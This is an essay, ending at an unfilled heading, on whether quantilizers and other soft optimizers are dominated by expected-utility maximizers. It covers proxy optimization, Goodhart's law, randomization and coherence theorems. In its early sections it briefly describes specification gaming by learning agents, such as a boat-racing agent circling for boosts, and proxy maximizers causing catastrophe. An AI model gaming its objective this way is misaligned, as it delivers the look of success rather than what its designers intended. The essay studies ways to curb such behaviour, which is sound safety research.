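# Are quantilizers and other soft optimizers dominated by expected-utility maximizers?

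## What soft optimizers are and what "dominated" can mean

A soft optimizer is an agent that favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, usually because it chooses partly at random. The best-known design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people ordinarily take. It is a proposed alternative to the expected-utility maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action and is the standard model of a rational agent in economics and decision theory.

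An obvious objection to quantilizers is that if the score measures what one truly values, a random pick from among the good actions can never beat the best of them and will usually fall short. Decision theorists call an option dominated when another available option does at least as well in every case under consideration and better in some. Whether soft optimizers are dominated therefore depends on what the score measures and which cases count, so the objection needs to specify both.

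### Utility, proxy and true value

An agent usually has to act without knowing every fact that bears on the result. Decision theory handles this by listing the possible states of the world, giving each state w a probability P(w), and writing U(a, w) for how good the result of action a would be in that state. The expected utility of a is the probability-weighted average over all the states:

U(a) = Σ P(w) · U(a, w)

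If utility equals the payout, a bet on a fair coin that pays 200 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 100. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, U(a).

All this presupposes a utility function, but the one someone writes down seldom captures everything they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when we care about education, or GDP when we care about welfare. The agent works with a proxy, U, while its designer cares about the true value, V. The hidden cost of an action, c = U − V, is the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true value.

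Machine learning has many examples of specification gaming. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling in place to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. In another case, simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

Neth uses a toy case to show where the harm comes from. True value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible point is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.6. If nobody can measure beauty and the agent maximizes happiness alone, it ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began at x = y = 3, but rises slightly, from 4, if it began at x = y = 2. So maximizing a proxy can leave things better than they were. The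 harm arises because the agent keeps trading away the unmeasured good until none remains, however much it was worth.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, later generalized this into the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, adopts Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, selecting on a noisy proxy favors lucky errors along with real quality. In the extremal kind, hard selection takes the agent outside the range where the proxy tracks the goal. In the causal kind, the agent changes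 a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, like someone carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial kind, other agents manipulate the proxy. Quantilizers mainly address extremal Goodhart, where a proxy can look sound under mild selection and then fail with little warning under harder selection.

How much a designer should fear the extremes depends on how the proxy's errors behave there. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tail of the proxy's error with the tail of the true goal, roughly how often each takes very large values. If the goal has the heavier tail, selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping. As the tail of the error grows heavier, further selection becomes useless and eventually lowers the expected true value. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable maximizer of expected proxy reward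 causes a catastrophe unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. The paper also shows that, under a technical condition, for any number of bits there exists some proxy with which a suitably constrained agent improves on the status quo, but a designer would still have to find that proxy and choose the constraint.

### The quantilizer

For example, an agent has 100 actions, numbered 1 to 100, and action i has the proxy score U(i) = i. The base distribution, γ, is the distribution over actions that the designer trusts. Here γ is uniform, so each action has probability 1/100. A q-quantilizer, for a fraction q between 0 and 1, proceeds as follows.

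1. It ranks the actions by U.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the γ-probability of each action, until the total reaches q. Everything further down drops out.
3. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to γ. An action that lies wholly inside the top fraction has probability γ(a)/q.
4. If the last action would carry the total past q, that action gets only the probability left over.

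With q = 0.1, the agent keeps actions 91 to 100 and takes each with probability 1/10. Its average score is 95.5, against 100 for the maximizer and 50.5 for an agent that samples from γ. The leftover rule matters when q is not a multiple of 0.01. At q = 0.025, the agent takes actions 100 and 99 with probability 0.4 each and action 98 with the remaining 0.2.

Ties at the boundary also need a convention, though the choice makes no substantive difference. Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead shares the leftover probability among them in proportion to γ, so that if actions 97 and 98 had the same score, each would get 0.1.

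"The top tenth" means a tenth of γ's probability, which need not be a tenth of the actions. If people took the same action half the time, and that action scored highest, a 0.1-quantilizer would take it every time.

At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates γ exactly. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that, by Carey's definition, chooses only among actions to which γ gives some probability. At every q, it never takes an action that never occurs under γ, whether that action would be brilliant or disastrous. Between the extremes, a q-quantilizer obeys a density-ratio cap, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. Lowering q raises the proxy score but loosens the cap.

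Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, describes a maximizer that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor suggested letting γ weight actions by how likely a human would be to perform them. The utility function then favors good outcomes, including those reached by means that people rarely use, while γ keeps the agent's behavior close to what is predictable. An agent trying to cure cancer might find that it could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If γ gives that plan very little weight, a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it, however well the plan scores.

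An older, related idea is satisficing, which means settling for any action that is good enough. A well-known problem with satisficing is that one effective way to get a good-enough result is to build a maximizer and hand it the problem. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximizer may be a fine way to satisfice but need not be a good way to quantilize, since a suitable γ makes such delegation very improbable. This reply depends heavily on the choice of γ, as Taylor acknowledged. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where the ordinary actions in γ tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

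Trusting γ means assuming only that the hidden cost, averaged over γ, is at most some number k. The designer need not vouch for any single action. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it. Carey justifies the assumption by analogy with teaching. A good teacher may leave something out of the explicit instructions, but the demonstrations must then show it. Together with the density-ratio cap, this assumption yields the quantilizer's guarantee on expected hidden cost.

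LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. When q is not too small, one can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many actions from γ, scoring them, and picking at random from the best fraction q of the sample. For very small q, where most of the interesting gains might lie, this method requires impractically many draws.

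### Softmax choice, KL penalties and best-of-N

Other soft optimizers are used much more widely than quantilizers. One is softmax, which chooses each action a with probability proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β). The parameter β sets the softness. A very large β gives a distribution close to γ, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring action. Unlike a quantilizer, softmax has no cut-off, so poor actions keep a small chance of being chosen.

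A KL-penalized policy is the probability distribution that maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from γ, which is the average log-ratio between the chosen distribution and γ. The solution is softmax choice with the same β. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of tuning language models on people's judgements, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the resulting policy in this exponential form.

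Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) call it a widely used method for aligning language models. It maximizes within the sample, so it is soft only because the sample is random and finite. A variant, soft best-of-N, also randomizes the final pick, giving higher-scoring candidates more probability.

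These designs behave as follows on the 100 actions, with settings chosen so that the three soft optimizers take action 100 about equally often.

| Agent | Chance of taking action 100 | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (samples from γ) | 1% | 50.5 |
| Softmax choice, β = 10 | 9.5% | 90.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 91.4 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 95.5 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 |

The quantilizer scores higher than the other two soft optimizers because it gives each of the top ten actions as much probability as the cap allows and gives the other actions none.

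Soft optimization is different from risk aversion. An agent whose utility rises ever more slowly with money will turn down some gambles with a high average payout, but it still maximizes expected utility. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI contrasted it with quantilizers because this type of risk aversion is compatible with expected-utility maximization. A quantilizer does not maximize the expected value of its own utility function, whatever shape that function has.

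### Three charges

Someone who says that maximizers dominate soft optimizers may have any of three charges in mind.

In the mildest sense, a soft optimizer is dominated if its expected score is lower than the maximizer's under one fixed utility function and one set of probabilities. The 0.1-quantilizer is dominated in this sense, since its expected score on the proxy U is 4.5 points lower. But a loss in U may not be a loss in anything people care about. The fact that the maximizer obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory doesn't settle this either. Those axioms are conditions on preference, such as transitivity, that make an agent representable as a maximizer of some utility function. As Neth points out, an agent can satisfy all of them while maximizing a function that diverges arbitrarily from what anyone cares about.

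Statewise dominance is a stronger claim. It keeps the utility function fixed but ignores how probable each state is. A rival policy must do at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If action i yields exactly i in every state, always taking action 100 dominates the quantilizer in this sense too. But suppose action 100 is the coin bet, paying 200 on heads and nothing on tails, while the other actions still pay their own numbers for certain. Each action's expected payoff is unchanged, so the maximizer still takes action 100. On tails it gets 0 while the quantilizer averages 85.5, so the maximizer no longer dominates the quantilizer. However, an agent that the maximizer doesn't dominate may still be dominated by another policy. In this case, a policy that keeps the 10% chance of action 100 and puts the other 90% on action 99 dominates the quantilizer, averaging 109.1 on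 heads and 89.1 on tails against the quantilizer's 105.5 and 85.5.

The third charge, dominance across true values, concerns what the designer cares about. As far as the designer knows, V could be any of a set of candidates. One policy dominates another across that set if its expected true value is at least as high for every candidate and higher for some. A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it in this way. Carey's analysis belongs here because its standard is good performance across a whole class of plausible performance measures, not just on the explicit reward. If the set contains only V = U, the charge is just that the soft optimizer has a lower expected score.

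Adding candidates for V can change the verdict on dominance, depending on which candidates are added. Suppose there are two: either V equals U for every action, or V is 100 lower than U for action 100 and equal to U for the rest. The maximizer gets 100 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the 0.1-quantilizer gets 95.5 and 85.5. Neither dominates the other, but always taking action 99 yields 99 in both cases and so dominates the quantilizer. A designer who knows that U could be wrong only about action 100 should avoid that action.

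Now let the hidden cost of 100 fall on any one of the 100 actions, or on none. Its average under γ is then at most 1, so k = 1. No policy dominates the 0.1-quantilizer across these 101 candidates. Suppose a rival's average proxy score is higher by some amount e > 0. To do no worse when the cost falls on a given action, the rival can give that action at most e/100 more probability than the quantilizer does. Within that limit, the rival gains most by moving e/100 from action 91 to each of the nine actions above it, but this raises the average by only 0.45e, so no such rival exists. If e = 0, the rival can't give any action more probability than the quantilizer does, so it must be the quantilizer itself.

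The maximizer is admissible across the same 101 candidates, because no other policy matches its score of 100 when V = U. Admissibility alone is therefore not enough to choose between the maximizer and the quantilizer. A designer who thought all the candidates equally likely would still take action 100, while one who judged policies by their worst case would prefer the quantilizer, whose lowest score is 85.5, compared with 0 for the maximizer.

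The first question about a particular randomizing agent is therefore whether its score is the true utility function or only a proxy. If the utility function is known and the agent has it, the remaining questions are whether randomizing could ever raise expected utility, and whether a lower score makes an agent incoherent or exploitable. If the score is a proxy, the next questions are what the agent is in effect maximizing, and then whether a Bayesian correction of the proxy would do better. After that, the question is whether some fixed action might serve just as well as randomizing. The last question is whether the agent's choices remain consistent when the menu of actions changes and when it acts many times instead of once.

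## When the utility function is known: why randomizing cannot raise expected utility

If an agent's score is its true utility function, a short proof shows that, for a single choice made with settled beliefs, choosing at random cannot give it a higher expected utility than taking its best action. Randomizing can help when one of the proof's assumptions fails, as happens in some games, for agents that forget, and when finding the best action takes a lot of time or computation.

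### The proof

A policy π gives each action a the probability π(a), and these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of a policy averages over the agent's draw as well as over the states of the world. Averaging over the states first turns U(a, w) into U(a), which leaves

U(π) = Σ π(a) · U(a)

A policy's expected utility is therefore a weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions. Call the highest of those M. The policy falls short of M by

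M − U(π) = Σ π(a) · (M − U(a))

No action has an expected utility above M, so no term on the right is negative. The shortfall is zero only if every action the agent might take has an expected utility of M. Randomizing among tied best actions therefore doesn't lower expected utility, but any worse action the agent might take lowers it by that action's probability times the gap between M and the action's expected utility.

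Randomizing cannot raise expected utility because expected utility is linear in probabilities. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) makes the more general point that randomizing can't help whenever a mixture of policies is worth no more than the average value of the policies in it. Anyone who claims that randomizing is strictly better must therefore value some mixture above that average. Even if there are infinitely many actions and none is best, some action does at least as well as the random draw does on average.

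In the example with 100 actions, where action i is worth i and γ is uniform, the losses are as follows.

| q | Actions the quantilizer may take | Expected utility | Loss against the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 91 to 100 | 95.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 51 to 100 | 75.5 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

When q is a multiple of 0.01, the loss is (100q − 1)/2. In general, a quantilizer loses nothing only if the best action and any tied with it have a total probability of at least q under γ.

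A dislike of risk doesn't change the result. Suppose action 100 is again the coin bet on 200 or nothing, and the agent's utility is the square root of the payout. The bet then has an expected utility of about 7.07 and action 99 has a utility of about 9.95, so the maximizer switches to action 99. Tossing a coin to decide between them gives an expected utility of about 8.51, which is worse than taking action 99.

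### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that U is the right standard, not a proxy, and that it includes whatever matters about how the agent chooses. Icard notes that people often see randomized decisions as fairer. Someone with one spare ticket and two equally deserving friends may prefer tossing a coin to picking either friend. Tossing the coin is then a third action with its own utility, and a maximizer would choose it.

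The agent's beliefs must also be a single, fixed probability distribution over the states. Without one, the agent can't calculate U(a), so randomizing against an unknown hidden cost needs separate treatment.

The outcome must depend only on the action taken, not on the probability the agent gave it. Action 95, for example, must have the same result whether the agent draws it at random or chooses it outright.

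Finally, the result applies only if finding the best action takes no effort. The proof compares a random draw with action 100 but leaves out the effort of learning that action 100 is the best.

### An opponent who predicts the agent

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and gets 0 if they match. Its opponent knows the probability p with which the agent shows heads, but can't see the agent's coin before choosing. The opponent will show whichever side the agent is more likely to show, so the agent wins with probability min(p, 1 − p). This probability is 0 if the agent always shows the same side, and 1/2 if it tosses a fair coin.

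The proof fails here because the state of the world, the opponent's coin, depends on the agent's policy. Icard's example is a penalty kick. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive to the other side. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, each player goes left or right with equal probability.

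The proof applies again when the opponent's probabilities don't depend on the agent's. If the agent believes that its opponent will show heads 60% of the time, it expects to win 60% of the games by always showing tails, but only half by tossing a fair coin. Even in equilibrium, where both players toss fair coins, tossing does no better than always showing heads or always showing tails. Tossing a fair coin is useful because it gives a clever opponent no pattern to exploit.

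A quantilizer gets some of this benefit, but its probabilities come from γ and q, not from the game. Suppose an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities can block any one of the 100 actions, so that it yields 0. An agent that always takes action 100 gets nothing. Against the 0.1-quantilizer, the opponent does best to block action 100, which still leaves an expected utility of 85.5. A 0.14-quantilizer gets about 86.4. Drawing from the same top 14 actions with probabilities inversely proportional to their scores gives about 86.7, because the opponent then gains equally from blocking any of them.

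### Imperfect recall

Randomizing can also help an agent that can't tell its own decisions apart. The standard example is in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar is planning his trip home. The second exit off the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike to him, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

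If he plans always to exit, he gets 0. If he plans always to continue, he gets 1. No deterministic plan takes him home. Now suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection, making a fresh draw each time. His expected utility is

(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Randomizing helps because the same p governs two decisions, so the driver's expected utility is not linear in p. A single coin toss in the bar between "always exit" and "always continue" would give only the average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that drawing a whole plan in advance never beats the best deterministic plan. Randomizing afresh at each decision can beat it only if the agent may face the same decision more than once on a single path and can't tell the occasions apart. Forgetting a fact learned earlier does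 not by itself make randomizing better.

A quantilizer can exploit this. Let γ be a fair coin between continuing and exiting, and score each action by what the driver gets if he always takes it, so that continuing scores 1 and exiting 0. A 0.75-quantilizer then continues with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which is the optimal probability for this driver. It therefore beats every deterministic driver with the same memory, even though the utility function is fully known. A driver who could count the exits would get 4. The quantilizer's advantage also depends on someone having chosen q well, since any q of 0.5 or less makes the driver always continue.

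The example is better known for a puzzle about what the driver should think once he reaches an intersection. If he has planned always to continue, he may reason that he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 2, twice as much as his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected. The difficulty remains under the optimal random plan, where he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first and so gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that if he could then reset p for the rest of the trip, he would choose 1/3 instead of 2/3.

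Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are consistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues for modelling such problems so that no two decisions on the same path share an information set, which removes the paradox. This dispute is about how the driver reasons on the road, so it doesn't affect his calculation in the bar, where the random plan is worth 4/3 and the best deterministic plan is worth 1.

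Icard shows that limited memory matters in more ordinary problems too. Suppose a driver must decide whether to stop at a stop sign at an empty intersection. A police officer is watching with probability 0.1, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs a total of 1.1^K because wear on the car compounds. At a single sign the driver should stop, and tossing a coin would only raise the expected cost. Over 35 signs the best plan is to skip any three, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember his earlier choices can't carry it out. Always stopping costs about 28.1, and always skipping costs 70 in expected fines alone. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, which is lower than either.

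In another of Icard's examples, an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both are equally likely at the start. The agent's memory has only two states, one for each guess. The best deterministic agent starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently at the first tails. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance by 500, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. An agent that switches back with probability 0.03 whenever it sees heads is right about 77% of the time, however long the series runs.

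### Costly search

Suppose the 100 actions still have the scores 1 to 100, but the agent doesn't know which action has which score and loses half a point for each score it checks. It then does much better with best-of-10 sampling, which yields 91.4 − 5 = 86.4 on average, than by scoring every action and taking the best, which yields 100 − 50 = 50.

Most of that gain comes from stopping early. If every arrangement of the scores is equally likely, the agent could check ten different actions from a fixed list and get 86.8 on average, slightly more than from random draws, which sometimes repeat an action. Once it has its ten scores, it should take the best, because picking randomly among the better ones would incur the loss shown in the proof.

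But a fixed list is reliable only if the assumption about the arrangement is right. If the actions were filed from worst to best, the first ten would include nothing better than 10. Random draws yield 86.4 on average for every arrangement, so the agent doesn't need to assume anything about it.

### The dispute over whether randomness ever helps a reasoner

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, argues that adding randomness improves an algorithm only if some step was doing worse than random. He imagines someone trying to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations by entering 0-0-0-0 again and again. Trying random combinations would be much better, taking 160,000 attempts on average. But anyone who knows why repeating 0-0-0-0 is foolish also knows enough to try each combination once, in order, which halves the average and can't take more than 160,000 attempts. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions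 where an adversary is trying to predict the agent, or where using all one's knowledge would take more computation than it is worth.

His follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, takes on an apparent counterexample. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts by picking the side with more weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that picks each side with probability proportional to its weight makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes in expectation. With 16 experts, the best of whom errs ten times, these limits are about 34 and 19 mistakes.

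Yudkowsky answers that both limits describe the worst case, in which the environment behaves like an opponent who can foresee the deterministic predictions but not the random ones. The improved limit would no longer hold if the opponent had a copy of the random numbers. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, and it did in a few informal simulations that a commenter ran on one simple set-up with independent experts.

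Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, defended worst-case analysis in the comments. In one of his examples, a string of n digits contains n/4 ones, all in the left half or all in the right, and the task is to find which half. With 1,000 digits, checking in any deterministic order may take 251 checks, because the ones could be in the positions checked last. Checking digits at random finds a one after about four checks on average, wherever the ones are.

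Aaronson accepted the linearity argument that, once the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, some deterministic method does at least as well as any random one. But when Yudkowsky wrote that one should work from the distribution "once you know" it, Aaronson replied that this was "an enormous 'once,'" because programmers seldom know those probabilities.

Whether randomness saves computing time is a separate question. Most computer scientists believe that P = BPP, meaning that every yes-or-no problem a randomized algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error also has a fast deterministic algorithm, but nobody has proved it. Researchers are still looking for deterministic substitutes for sampling, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems that can be written as expectations of random products.

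Icard accepts much of the case against randomness but thinks it overlooks memory. He allows that an agent may randomize because it has run out of time to think and the best option it has found involves randomizing, like a kicker who can't outguess the goalkeeper. More thought might turn up something better. But he argues that limited memory can justify randomizing even for an agent that can work out the best plan without effort. With enough memory, an agent that randomizes as it goes behaves like one that picks a deterministic program at random at the start, and the best of those programs does at least as well. An agent with limited memory may not be able to store those programs. This seems right, and the stop signs and the two-state guesser show that randomness can help even without an intelligent adversary.

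None of this gives a quantilizer an advantage over an agent that maximizes over whole policies, including random ones. Such an agent would toss the fair coin in matching pennies and continue with probability 2/3 on the highway. It could also copy the quantilizer wherever that was the best policy available, so it would never do worse unless the effort of finding the best policy outweighed the gain. If a randomizing agent has a known utility function, faces no opponent that predicts it, can tell its decisions apart, and can find the best policy with negligible effort, then any probability it gives to an inferior action lowers its expected utility, and a maximizer of that function dominates it.

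## Whether a lower expected score makes the agent incoherent or exploitable

The 0.1-quantilizer's shortfall of 4.5 points in U doesn't show that it is incoherent or exploitable, because its choices may fit some other utility function. An agent is incoherent if no single utility function could account for its choices, and exploitable if someone can strip it of things it values by making it a series of offers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the same point in proposing penalties for incoherence in language models. Each penalty is zero whenever some objective could rationalize a model's behavior. Coherence doesn't restrict which objective that is, so the penalties can only complement other ways of evaluating a model.

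On a single menu, the quantilizer passes this test. Suppose a new utility function assigns 1 to actions 91 to 100 and 0 to the rest. Each of the top ten actions then maximizes expected utility, and the random draw only breaks ties. This is a weak defense, because any choice maximizes expected utility under a function that gives every action the same value. To show that an agent is incoherent, a critic needs either several choices that no single utility function fits or independent evidence of what the agent prefers.

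### The coherence argument

According to the coherence argument, an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky gives an informal version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), beginning with circular preferences. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one penny less. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

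Inconsistent exchange rates have a similar effect. Suppose Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges. Inconsistent probabilities can also lead to a sure loss. Someone who assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails values a promise of 0.8 apples, paid whichever way the coin lands, at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will therefore trade a whole apple for it and lose 0.2 apples.

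Yudkowsky's last case adapts the Allais paradox, an experiment on choice under risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u(1M) > 0.9 · u(5M). The second requires 0.45 · u(5M) > 0.5 · u(1M), which is the same as 0.9 · u(5M) > u(1M). No utility function fits both preferences.

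To exploit this, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings. A gives a certain $1 million, and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets nothing or plays the gamble the switch shows. Before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lets the gamble go ahead, the person now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved one or two pennies, depending on the coin.

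In all these cases the agent loses by its own standards. Yudkowsky cites Wald's complete class theorem for the general claim, but he concedes in a footnote that his own demonstrations are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist."

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The result that people most often cite for expected utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

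- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a p chance of X and otherwise Z to a p chance of Y and otherwise Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

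Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. *On The Independence Axiom* emphasizes that u need not measure how much the agent enjoys each outcome. We construct u from the gambles the agent would take, so it also encodes the agent's attitude to risk.

A quantilizer is a rule for sampling an action from a lottery determined by U, γ and q. The rule doesn't specify which lotteries the agent prefers. If the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected U, its preferences are coherent because they satisfy every axiom, and any fault is in how it chooses, since it fails to act on those preferences when it draws action 91.

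The axioms rule out an agent that prefers its own random draw to taking any of the actions outright. If an agent prefers action A to action B, independence (with X = Z = A and Y = B) requires it to prefer A to any random draw between the two as well. So anyone who thinks the randomness is valuable in itself, as some readings of the KL penalty suggest, must either give up an axiom or include how the action was chosen in the outcome, as with the coin toss for the spare ticket.

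The theorem has no premise or conclusion about dominated strategies, so the coherence argument must also show that violating an axiom leads to a loss.

### Whether any theorem supplies the missing step

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the usual theorems proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes his critique as mostly a list of existing results that don't prove this claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show when preferences can be represented by expected utility, but they don't concern dominance. Dutch book arguments, which construct bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

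Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Someone might have no preference between two jobs, A and B, and still have none after the salary for A drops slightly, turning it into A−. If this person had been indifferent between A and B, the pay cut would have made them prefer B. Their lack of preference is therefore a gap rather than indifference, and gaps violate completeness.

A gap can lead the person to swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with a worse version of the original job. But the person's preferences don't require either swap. Thornley proposes a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has given up A for B refuses A− and keeps B. Thornley argues that an agent can follow the rule without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later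 choices.

One reply in the discussion of Thornley's critique is that the result he wants follows trivially from the complete class theorem. That is hard to accept, because the theorem assumes completeness. *Why Not Subagents?* offers a more substantial reply, that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. In a comment on it, Thornley answers that the argument considers only one decision rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that is worse according to at least one of its utility functions.

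That veto rule can go wrong. Suppose one part of an agent ranks A above A− and A− above B, while another part ranks B above A and A above A−. The agent holds A− and could swap it for B, then B for A. The first part vetoes the swap to B, so the agent keeps A− even though both parts prefer A to A−. An agent that looked ahead could make both trades without deciding how A compares with B. Thornley seems right that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't logically require completeness, but this doesn't settle whether real agents would drift toward completeness anyway.

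*Let’s look for coherence theorems* goes further by constructing an undominated strategy that no expected-utility maximizer would follow, even though the ranking of outcomes in the game is complete. A player can refuse to play, which gives a neutral outcome, or pick a whole number. The player loses if the pick matches a hidden number and wins otherwise. No strategy dominates refusing, because any pick might match. But suppose winning is worth a and losing costs b, both measured from the neutral outcome. Picking n has an expected utility of

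a − (a + b) · P(n)

There are infinitely many numbers, so whatever the player believes, some must have probabilities small enough to make this positive. A maximizer would therefore always play.

The counterexample needs infinitely many possibilities. The post derives the claim for one-turn games from the complete class theorem. It presumably assumes finitely many options, since a single choice from all the whole numbers would recreate the counterexample. It leaves open whether the claim holds for games of several turns with a fixed limit on their length. The example also shows that being undominated is a weak requirement. As a commenter pointed out, refusing to play is undominated simply because playing could lead to a loss, however good the odds are.

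None of this helps a quantilizer whose preferences really are given by U, because those preferences are already complete. It also breaks Thornley's rule within a single menu whenever it chooses action 91 over action 100. Incomplete preferences excuse an agent for choosing arbitrarily between options it can't compare, but this quantilizer has already ranked its options.

### Avoiding the pump by planning

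The Allais pump also depends on how the agent treats its earlier plans. As *On The Independence Axiom* explains, Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that the independence axiom follows from two conditions on choice over time. These are dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan it made, and consequentialism, which in decision theory means that its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. An agent that gives up consequentialism can keep dynamic consistency, violate independence, and still avoid the pump.

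The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute chooser pays a penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there, even after the toss has made the certain million available, so it never pays a second penny to end up where it began. A sophisticated chooser also avoids that two-penny loss, because it predicts that it would change its mind and pay to move the switch back, and so doesn't pay to move it in the first place.

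*On The Independence Axiom* concludes that violating independence needn't be irrational, which seems a fair reply to the money pump. But both ways of avoiding the pump have a drawback. The resolute chooser turns down a certain million that it now prefers to the gamble, and the sophisticated chooser keeps the 50% chance of $1 million although it would rather have had the 45% chance of $5 million. An agent that makes a fresh random draw at every step also can't plan in these ways, because it has no settled plan to carry out.

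### Savage's axioms and dominated acts

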